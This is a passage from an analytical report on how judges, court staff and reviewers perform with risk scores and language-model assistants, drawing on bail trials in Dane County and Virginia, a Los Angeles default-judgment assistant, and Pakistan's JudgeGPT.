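Reviewers and the algorithm together make fewer mistakes than either makes alone. Compared with reviewers alone, mistakes against the shop fall by 60 per cent, but mistakes against buyers fall by only 25 per cent. Buyers whose case rests on their own evidence do worse than before.

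With a different mix of disputes, buyers as a group do worse under the combination. If half of the 1,000 disputes depend on the buyer's own evidence, reviewers alone would make 175 mistakes, the algorithm alone 225, and the combination 165. Compared with reviewers alone, the combination would increase mistakes against buyers from 125 to 145 and reduce those against the shop from 50 to 20. The company could still truthfully report that the combination makes fewer mistakes than either reviewers or the algorithm alone.

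The numbers are invented, but there is a reason to expect real errors to follow the same pattern. A company designs its own records and can supply them in whatever form the software processes best. The buyer's evidence is more often of a kind that the software has no data field for.

Parties that appear in many disputes have other advantages. A shop with 1,000 disputes can treat occasional wrong decisions as a cost of business, but a buyer with only one dispute can't make up for a wrong decision by winning the next. The shop can also compare results across its cases to learn which documents tend to help, and submit them every time. It will probably notice and complain if a flaw in the algorithm hurts it, whereas buyers hurt by a flaw each see only their own lost case. Flaws that favour the shop may therefore last longer, and because an algorithm is consistent, they affect every similar dispute.

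An algorithm could also help a party who appears only once. A reviewer who deals with the same company every week may come to trust it or may worry about losing its business. An algorithm that isn't told who the parties are can't favour the company for either reason. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

### Counting errors by group and by side

Before adopting a combined process, a company or court can compare the person alone, the algorithm alone and the two together on a sample of cases that experts have labelled. For each of the three, it should measure how often valid claims are refused, which harms claimants, and how often invalid claims are upheld, which harms respondents. It should report both rates separately for each group of claimants and respondents it cares about, and for parties who appear once and those who appear often.

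The table can miss a large effect if it leaves out the group affected. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges in Virginia had followed the sentencing algorithm, racial disparities might have risen slightly, but the largest change would have been a rise in the incarceration of defendants under 23 relative to older defendants, which a table broken down only by race would not show.

Breaking the results down further by case type shows which kinds of dispute account for a loss, and so which ones reviewers might handle better without advice. Recording how often reviewers override the algorithm in favour of and against each group also helps, because Green and Chen's participants treated the two races differently even though predictions improved for both.

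All three columns should cover the same cases, and the company should record the direction of each difference, to avoid the problem in the parole experiment. A random sample is likely to provide too few labels for small groups. If about 15 per cent of valid claims fail, 400 labelled valid claims from each of two groups would measure the difference in their failure rates with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Halving that margin requires 1,600 from each group.

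## Giving judges a risk score

Researchers have come closest to this kind of comparison in US criminal courts, where many judges see a risk score before they decide on bail or a sentence. Simulations had suggested that such scores could greatly reduce crime or detention. When real judges received the scores, their decisions changed a little, but crime, missed court dates and time in jail hardly changed.

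### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment scores a defendant's risk without an interview. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court employees looked up each defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates, and entered them into a program. The program adds points for each fact and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It does not use race or gender.

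The scores don't include a recommendation for the judge, so each county adds rules that convert them into one, based on local law, policy and resources. In Dane County the recommendation was either release on a signed promise to return to court or cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit before going home.

A recommendation combines a forecast with a policy choice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe a large mid-Atlantic city that has its own risk score and recommends detention only for defendants who score 6 for new crime, about 16 per cent of cases. If the city had set the threshold at 5, it would have recommended detaining more people without changing its forecast for any of them.

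These are simple statistical tools, far weaker than current AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal court or parole system, Pennsylvania's parole board, that uses more advanced machine learning. They also report mixed evidence on whether such methods predict crime better than simpler ones, perhaps because a complex model can find little more in a few facts about age and criminal record. The judge in Dane County also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, which the score does not use but a current language model could read.

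### What the simulations promised

The best-known case for risk scores is a study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. The researchers trained an algorithm made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They then simulated a court that followed its predictions; no judge used the tool. They used the comparison of strict and lenient judges described earlier to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In the simulation, crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, could fall by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail, or detention could fall by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. Racial disparities would also shrink.

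The simulated gains were large because the judges seemed to rank defendants poorly. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 per cent. They tended to release high-risk defendants who faced minor charges, and they treated low-risk defendants who faced serious charges as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not only the riskiest. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it copied their general habits without their inconsistency from case to case.

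Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting the algorithm make only the decisions where those mistakes occurred would have improved results, but whether letting it make every decision would have done so depends on how one weighs detention against crime. This is a weaker claim than Kleinberg and colleagues', and it supports a combined process over replacing the judge.

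### The trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. One court commissioner, a judicial officer whom the studies call the judge, held the vast majority of the hearings. He received a printout with the scores and the recommendation in about half of the cases. Hearings usually took three to seven minutes.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed a slightly updated version of the same data. Their counts show how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation:

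| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, score recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, score recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but the judge agreed with it about that often without seeing it. Showing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. The changes in the judge's decisions went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the share of defendants who got cash bail stayed at about 25 per cent.

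The judge's error rate did not change significantly, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants. In the earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues reported what they called only suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap.

The score would probably have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. For new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues find the judge clearly preferable if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and they didn't favour the score at any ratio tested.

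Part of this result may come from the county's threshold for recommending cash bail. The score recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, set cash bail in about 25 per cent. A stricter rule will usually lead to more needless bail even if it ranks defendants just as well. The county might have got a better result from the same forecasts with more lenient rules.

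Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that showing the judge the score would help only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag, and that limiting it to those cases would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point. They gave the same recorded facts to Llama 3, an early open language model, and it also recommended needless cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. The model saw neither the police account nor the lawyers' arguments, so this result doesn't show how well current models would do with a full file.

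These analyses cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers the full data, in which the score had a clearer effect on decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 per cent were released on a promise when the court had the score and 58 per cent when it did not. But the share of all defendants who committed a new crime was 28 per cent when the court had the score and 27 per cent when it did not, a difference that is probably due to chance. The score also made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

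Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score did a poor job of separating defendants by risk, since those with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail also seems to have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave after release on a promise but not after a stricter decision, and that the rest would act the same way in either case.

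The commissioner had expected a different result. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes an interview, held before the results were known, in which he called the score "the best tool I have" and said he believed it improved his decisions. Asked what he would say if it had no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail, he answered, "I'd be astonished." A court that had only surveyed its judges would have concluded that the tool worked.

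He also said that he had become better at guessing the scores when he didn't have them. If so, the trial somewhat understates the score's effect, because it had some influence even in cases without a printout. He paid little attention to the recommendation because he doubted that the county's rules were based on evidence. He looked mainly at the score for missing court and the facts behind it.

One early result favours the score. In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied much less when the judge had the printout. This may be an improvement if fairness means consistency, but it isn't proof of one, because consistent decisions can still be wrong.

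### Overrides with a purpose in Virginia

In Virginia, judges had aims that the risk score did not cover. The state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off for being recommended an alternative punishment. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges did respond to the recommendation, but fewer than half of the defendants who received one avoided jail or prison.

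Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. These effects cancelled out, so incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't fall overall. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the change in sentencing reduced crime, as it should have if the score had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to get higher risk scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. With the score in use, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. This is an example of the omitted payoff problem described earlier, because the judges had an aim besides preventing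 crime. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that this problem led earlier studies, including the New York simulation, to overestimate judges' errors.

Judges also overrode the score differently by race, which is harder to defend. They were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant with the same score. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the score.

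The score's influence seemed to fade over the years, perhaps because judges did not find it useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as evidence against the common fear that judges will come to rely too much on algorithms. This is somewhat reassuring about short numerical scores, which a judge can easily ignore.

### When a recommendation gives cover

A recommendation can change decisions without giving the judge new information about the defendant, because it changes who gets the blame if things go wrong. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders allowed judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores but included no provision for shortening anyone else's. Yet sentences fell on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who then reoffends is far worse for a judge than jailing someone harmless. A low score may have made leniency safer for judges by protecting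 them from criticism.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the forecast by studying bail cases in which judges sometimes got a recommendation and sometimes didn't. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Elections can make judges less lenient. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual practice soon after the vote.

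### The judges whose overrides helped

A trial with essentially one judge can't show whether other judges would use the score better. The data from the mid-Atlantic city cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges there didn't follow the algorithm's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

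Angelova and colleagues tested whether these overrides improved decisions. A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more people, which is a difference in values rather than skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, and 20 per cent of those released miss court or are arrested again. If that figure would have been 17 per cent had the algorithm released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores, the judge's choices raised misconduct by 3 percentage points without releasing any more people.

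On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

This seems to contradict the Dane County result, where the score alone did worse than the judge. But the two studies used different scores and made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as Dane County had set it, with its stricter threshold for cash bail, while Angelova and colleagues tested only how well the algorithm ranked people.

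The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the score left out. They didn't override the score more often than the other judges or use the facts behind it differently. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also harder on people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They gave too little weight to more predictive warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a victim.

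Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people, although the arrest was almost irrelevant to the risk other defendants posed. The better judges were about as experienced as the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Courts can't reliably limit overrides of the algorithm to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who they are. Training may be more practical, such as teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances before they set bail. But the findings about what the better judges noticed are only suggestive, and nobody has shown that other judges would improve by copying them.

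Most of the useful information was already on paper. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Their advantage therefore did not come mainly from meeting the defendant, and a better algorithm might be able to use some of the same facts.

### Pooled studies of scores in use

Two reviews cover more courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk scores were associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). If 40 of every 100 defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, an odds ratio of 0.63 means about 30 would be. If 30 would otherwise have reoffended, 0.85 means about 27 would. These would be worthwhile improvements, but Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies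 to be at serious risk of bias and rated the evidence as weak. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that scores affected racial groups differently, but they also reported a lack of good studies.

Dane County shows how such bias can arise in observational studies, many of which compare results before and after a court adopts a score. The county introduced its score as one of several reforms. Around the same time, it cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48 and began sending text reminders of court dates. A before-and-after study could easily have attributed any resulting drop in jail time and missed hearings to the score. The randomised trial avoided this because the other reforms applied equally to cases with and without the printout.

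### Why so little of the simulated gain appeared

The New York simulation assumed that the court would follow every prediction of a more complex algorithm and that only misconduct mattered. In practice, a score helps only if it ranks people better than the judge already does, the judge changes decisions because of it, those changes are made in the right cases, and the new decisions change what happens next.

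In Dane County, showing judges the score brought about 56 more decisions per 1,000 defendants into line with the recommendation. If bail affects the conduct of about 5 per cent of defendants, only about three of those 56 people would behave differently. Some of the 56 got a stricter decision and others a more lenient one, so these effects would partly cancel out. The 5 per cent is an average and may not hold for borderline cases, but the true effect on crime would have to be many times larger than this rough estimate before a trial of this size could detect it.

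A court could discover most of these problems early. Before it shows anyone a score, it can calculate the score for past defendants and check whether those with high scores missed court more often. It can also calculate scores for new cases for a few months without showing them to judges, and record how often the judges' decisions agree with them. Without that baseline, Dane County's 75.5 per cent agreement would have looked like evidence that the score strongly influenced judges.

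Once judges see the score, the court should track how often they override it. If they override it very often, the tool can't achieve much, however accurate it is. In Virginia, breaking down overrides by age would soon have shown that judges were overriding the score for young defendants, and the state could then have decided whether it wanted them to.

The outcomes of overridden cases can show whether the overrides help, but they are easy to misread. In the mid-Atlantic city, people whom judges released against the algorithm's recommendation got into trouble 14.8 percentage points more often than people whom judges released in line with it. This suggests that the algorithm can distinguish higher risk from lower risk, but it doesn't show that the releases were mistakes, since a court that wants to keep most people out of jail must accept some higher-risk releases. Because of the selective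 labels problem, the court can't check overrides that detain someone.

### Lessons for civil disputes

Several of these findings are about how people respond to advice, so they probably apply to arbitrators and refund reviewers too. People who agree with an algorithm may have reached the same decision without it, and their confidence in it doesn't show that it helps. Some may be much better than others at judging when to override the same advice. They may also have aims that the algorithm doesn't account for. A reviewer might favour a buyer who seems poor, much as Virginia's judges favoured the young, and the company has to decide whether that is kindness or unequal treatment. Arbitrators don't face elections, but those who hope for more appointments may also find it safer to follow a recommendation than to explain why they didn't.

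The error rates are a poor guide to civil cases, which are usually about past events and have results that are harder to check. The scores also never use the kind of documents that contain much of the evidence in a civil dispute.

Refund disputes also differ from bail in that a correct decision gives the money to the right party at once. A better bail decision reduces crime only if it changes what the defendant does, and bail has only a weak effect on behaviour. If an algorithm led a payment company's reviewers to change 56 of every 1,000 decisions, 40 correctly and 16 wrongly, 24 more disputes per 1,000 would end correctly.

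## Giving judges and court staff a language model

A language model can read the documents in a civil case and point a judge or clerk to the relevant passages, which a risk score cannot do. The most informative experiment with such a tool concerns Los Angeles debt cases, in which usually only one side turns up.

### When the defendant never answers

If a company sues someone over an unpaid credit card and the defendant doesn't respond in time, the company can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. With that ruling, it can collect the money, for example from the defendant's wages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond to only 6 per cent of debt collection suits at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. In about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts,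 at least one person can't afford a lawyer, and it can be hard to know how to respond without one. Brian Xu, a law student on the project, argues in Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* that nobody should need a lawyer to understand how to respond.

Many of these plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders. California law requires them to document the debt before a court grants a default judgment. No defendant is there to point out a missing document, so only the court's staff can catch it. They receive as many as 30,000 requests a year and have about four minutes for each.

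Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases brought by debt buyers in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of the cases, because the plaintiff had sued too late or left out essential evidence. In another 10 per cent it should have reduced the amount, and in 32 per cent the plaintiff should first have corrected technical errors. The 4 per cent is only about eight cases, so the true share could plausibly be between 2 and 8 per cent. An earlier draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), reported an audit of 100 cases and put the share needing a reduction at 4 per cent rather than 10, so that figure is uncertain too.

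The researchers used the majority label from three law students as the right answer, rather than the court's decision. The students labelled each case independently, following guidelines written by a practising lawyer, a law professor and court experts. Each student took 14 minutes per case on average. Their labels agreed 88 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the requirement. But most requirements are met in most cases, so people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.50 and 0.77 on the five requirements that anyone had marked as unmet. Some of the majority labels are therefore debatable.

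### How the assistant checks a file

The researchers built a "Default Assistant" that checks seven requirements:

- The plaintiff asks for no more than the original complaint claimed.
- A contract or monthly statement shows that the defendant agreed to the debt.
- Someone who knows the business records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
- The sworn evidence supports the balance that the lender wrote off.
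- It supports the date of the last payment, and the plaintiff sued within four years of that date.
- It supports the defendant's name and last known address.
- It traces each sale of the debt, from the original lender to the plaintiff.

An average file has about 55 pages, some of them scanned. Software converts them to text and, for each part of a requirement, retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. GPT-4.1, a language model, then picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the question. The software searches for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find, which removes invented quotations. The model uses the remaining passages to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and a short explanation with links to the file.

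If the assistant reports that the defendant last paid on 4 December 2022, the reviewer can follow the link to the relevant sentence in the complaint and check the date within seconds. The assistant can still misread a genuine passage or miss a page, and the reviewer makes the final decision.

### More accurate than the students, and perhaps than the assistant

The trial involved 66 law students, whom the researchers trained for 80 minutes and assigned at random to work with or without the assistant. Each reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement, a rise of 5.3 percentage points, and 25.9 per cent faster. The researchers also measured the assistant alone on the same cases, so we can look for synergy as well as augmentation:

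| Share of correct answers | Students alone | Assistant alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Sales of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Simple average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

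The trial shows clear augmentation, since the students did better with the assistant than without it. Together they also did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but this advantage is small and not statistically significant, so the trial suggests synergy but doesn't establish it. Even so, the result is better than the pooled experiments would lead one to expect. In those, when the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

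Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because only 89 of the 1,428 requirements in each group's 204 reviews were unmet. A reviewer who ticked "satisfied" every time, without opening a file, would have been right 93.8 per cent of the time. The published rates allow us to count the two kinds of error separately, at least approximately:

| | Students alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirements caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
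| Met requirements wrongly flagged, out of 1,339 | about 145 | about 75 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which mainly benefits the debt buyers. Students with the assistant also caught eight more defects, which benefits the absent defendants. Six of the eight were requests for more than the plaintiff had originally claimed. Students alone caught 11 of 18 such requests and students with the assistant caught 17, but overall accuracy on that requirement hardly changed because false alarms rose too. Of the 11 major defects that should have stopped a judgment altogether, students caught 8 alone and 9 with the assistant.

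### Wrong advice and changed names

To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues looked at the requirements where the assistant's recommendation was wrong, and compared how often students got them right with and without the assistant. Students who saw the wrong advice did slightly worse, so they relied on it too much in some cases, but they still corrected most of the mistakes. The benefit of following correct advice outweighed the harm of following wrong advice.

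The students must also have rejected a good deal of correct advice. By the averages in the table, the assistant made about 104 mistakes and the students working with it made about 90. If they corrected more than half of the assistant's mistakes, at most 52 remained, so at least 38 of the students' errors came from overruling the assistant when it was right. Their overrides were right slightly more often than wrong, which is the condition for synergy that Campagner and colleagues proved.

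The researchers also tested whether the assistant's accuracy varied with the defendant's apparent race or sex. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, changing the defendant's name to one that people tend to associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men or women. The largest difference in average accuracy between any two groups was 0.76 percentage points, and they could rule out a difference of more than 2 points. Checking dates and amounts probably leaves less room for bias than judging a person's character.

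But this test covered only the assistant, so it can't show whether reviewers follow its advice differently for different defendants, as Green and Chen's participants did with a risk score. It also changed only the names, though an address or a list of purchases can reveal a good deal about someone's background. Worledge and colleagues leave those for future work.

### Ten minutes or four

The court's staff have more experience than the students, often months and hundreds of cases, but they have less than half as much time. The students also worked from an explicit checklist, which the court doesn't normally use. The students were much stricter than the court. In a random sample of about 90 requests, the court had refused none, although six had major defects.

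With four minutes instead of ten, reviewers working without the assistant might miss more defects, so it could improve accuracy more than it did in the trial. But it might not save time. The published times suggest that students spent nearly six minutes per case on the seven requirements without the assistant and a little over four with it. If staff already spend only four minutes, the assistant may help them check more thoroughly in that time rather than finish sooner.

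Law students can be poor stand-ins for judges. In the war-crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, the defendant's character influenced judges but not students. But checking a payment date requires less discretion than deciding an appeal, and the Los Angeles court is considering having clerks, who are often recent graduates, do the checking. The four-hour session is a bigger limitation, because reviewers may come to trust the assistant too much or too little over months of use. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

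### An assistant for Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and about 1.9 million cases were pending in its district courts in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), three economists describe how they and the country's judicial academy built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges, and tested it with 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, from 118 district courts.

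JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT retrieves ten passages and cites them in footnotes. A judge can use it for research, translation, summaries or drafting, or ask it how to decide a case, whereas the Los Angeles assistant has a fixed task.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to get JudgeGPT and a course on using it. Another 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. The JudgeGPT course had six evening lectures with practical assignments and an emphasis on checking the AI's answers against the sources.

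Mehmood and colleagues report that the targeted course increased use fourfold, but their login and message counts suggest a larger difference. Compared with judges who had no access, those assigned to the targeted course logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more messages, while those who got the tool with the general course logged in 10 more times and sent 25 more messages.

The course also led judges to ask for more help with improving and summarising text, which they can check against the original, and to ask fewer open legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent something. Judges sought information in nearly 60 per cent of all messages. But in about a fifth, they handed over a substantial part of the judicial work, such as deciding whether to grant bail in a smuggling case or how to reason an opinion, and gave the model little beyond the facts.

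### Where the 6.3 per cent comes from

Courts with a typical share of trained judges resolved 6.3 per cent more cases. Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers couldn't compare individual judges' output. Instead, they calculated each district's exposure, which is the share of its judges who were in the first group of 487 to get JudgeGPT and the targeted course, in March 2024. If 4 of a district's 20 judges were in that group, its exposure was 20 per cent, which was the median.

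They then compared how much the number of resolved cases changed in districts with more and less exposure. Suppose two districts each resolve 20,000 cases a year before the course. In 2024, one with no exposure resolves 22,000 and one with 20 per cent exposure resolves 23,848. The researchers would attribute the difference, 1,848 cases, to JudgeGPT and the course. In the real data they estimated

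extra cases resolved = 9,239 × exposure

after adjusting for permanent differences between districts, changes common to all districts in a year, and the numbers of judges and vacancies. At 20 per cent exposure this gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3 per cent of the average of about 29,200.

The result stayed positive when the researchers left out any one region, and districts with more and less exposure had looked similar beforehand. It still calls for caution, partly because judges volunteered to enrol. Those who enrolled were randomly assigned to courses, but districts with keener judges could have had higher exposure. National case closures also jumped from 3.3 million in 2023 to nearly 5 million in 2024. The method removes a rise that all districts share, but if closures rose more for some other reason in districts with many volunteers, the estimate would include that extra rise in JudgeGPT's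 effect.

The size of the effect is also surprising. The formula implies that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases if every judge took the course, nearly a third above the average. Yet these judges opened JudgeGPT only about three times every two weeks. In half of all district-years, courts resolved fewer than about 11,700 cases, so 1,848 more would be a rise of at least 16 per cent. More worryingly, the paper's summary statistics list exposure values as high as 48, which is impossible for a share of judges, so either that table or the exposure data must contain a mistake. The researchers had not preregistered court output as an outcome, and they had only one year of results after the course. A rise in resolved cases seems plausible, but the 6.3 per cent figure needs confirmation.

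### What the Pakistani trial could not measure

Appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases at median exposure, from an average of 19. The fall is borderline statistically significant and too small to matter much, but it is some evidence against the worry that judges were rushing. These were appeals to other judges within the district courts, and the researchers don't yet know how often a higher court will reverse the decisions. Appeals are also a weak test of whether decisions were right.

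The researchers used a language model to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course, and in 42 per cent for judges without the tool. The difference could be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent of the time. Even if the opinions became clearer, they may still favour the wrong party.

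To assess fairness, Mehmood and colleagues scored the wording of opinions for bias against women and in favour of Islam, and found no significant change. They didn't test whether women or religious minorities won more or less often than they should have. They also didn't check whether a sample of decisions was correct, and JudgeGPT never decided the cases alone, so the trial can't show synergy. At most, it shows that judges with the tool and the course resolve more cases than they otherwise would.

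In a later survey, 55 per cent of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week, presumably tools such as ChatGPT. Comparisons with this group therefore measure the benefit of JudgeGPT over whatever tools the judges had found for themselves.

### Highlighting helped and summaries did not

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested a narrower kind of AI help, for reading legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. In early 2022, 206 students from nine US law schools each read three complaints, answered factual questions about them, and judged whether the plaintiff should win. Students were randomly assigned to see the complaints as plain text or with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, or both.

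The highlighting came from the weight the AI gave each word in the complaint as it wrote its summary sentence. The software shaded words with more weight in darker blue. Students with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes on average, about 30 per cent less than the 22 minutes taken by students without AI. The summary alone saved no time, and students with both were slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 per cent in all four groups, and the AI made no detectable difference to students' views on who should win.

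It isn't clear why the highlighting worked. Students who had it were no more likely to answer a question correctly when the software had shaded the answer, and they didn't seem overconfident. The summary's failure is easier to understand. A reader who needs to know in which state the defendant has an address won't find it in a sentence stating that the defendant had wrongly tried to collect a debt, and still has to search the document.

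These results may not hold for current tools, which can write a much longer summary or answer the question directly. The researchers used only complaints for which two lawyers had rated the AI's summary fit to publish, so the experiment didn't test how students would cope with bad summaries. The students had no deadline, so they may have taken as long as they needed to find the answers. Nielsen and colleagues expect that under time pressure, highlighting would improve accuracy instead of saving time.

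### What was left to the person

| | Los Angeles | Pakistan | US law schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's part | Recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the evidence | Answered whatever the judge asked | Shaded words or wrote one sentence |
| The person's part | Checked the evidence and decided on each requirement | Chose when to use it and decided the case | Read the complaint and found the answers |
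| Correctness measured | Yes | No | Yes, for factual questions |
| AI tested alone | Yes | No | No |

Of the three tools, the Los Angeles assistant came closest to making the decision itself, since it gave an answer that the reviewer could simply accept. It was also the only one that clearly made people more accurate, possibly because reviewers could check an answer much faster than they could find one. The biggest time savings came on requirements where students would otherwise have searched many pages for one fact, such as a payment date. The requirement to trace each sale of the debt needs more reasoning, and the time saving on it was smaller and not statistically significant.

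Highlighting left every answer to the reader, and it saved time without improving accuracy. JudgeGPT could either leave the decision to the judge or suggest one, depending on the request. A judge can check its grammar corrections to a finished order by comparing the two versions, but checking its answer on who should win means working through the case again. That may be why training made such a difference to how judges used it.

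None of the experiments covers the hardest part of many disputes, which is deciding whether the person who signed a declaration is telling the truth, not just checking whether the file contains one.

### Fairness through capacity

A court with more capacity can be fairer even if its judges reason no better. People waiting for a decision about land or family support get it sooner, and staff have time to examine cases they would otherwise approve almost automatically. If the estimate for Pakistan is right, the 1,848 extra cases would be about an eighth of the average district's backlog of 15,000. But the court statistics don't show how long people waited, or whether judges cleared the easy cases first.

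The benefit could be greater in Los Angeles, where default judgments granted by mistake harm people who aren't there to object. Suppose 4 per cent of the 30,000 yearly requests, or 1,200, should fail. If staff with the assistant did as well as the students, who caught 9 of 11 major defects, they would stop about 980 of these. They would also wrongly flag a major defect in about 9 per cent of the other requests, or roughly 2,600. This may be acceptable, because a plaintiff with a valid claim can usually correct the papers or ask the court to look again, while a defendant may lose wages over a debt that was too old to sue on.

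The court might achieve most of this gain over its current record without AI. Students without the assistant caught 8 of 11 major defects, using a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. But they took nearly six minutes per case and wrongly flagged about twice as many requests as students with the assistant. The assistant would help by cutting the time for a careful check to close to the four minutes that staff have.

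Whether defendants benefit depends on how the court uses the extra capacity. Some of its judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which would take longer to apply by hand. But Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may also use AI to file more suits. If filings grow as fast as the court's capacity, staff will still have only about four minutes for each case.

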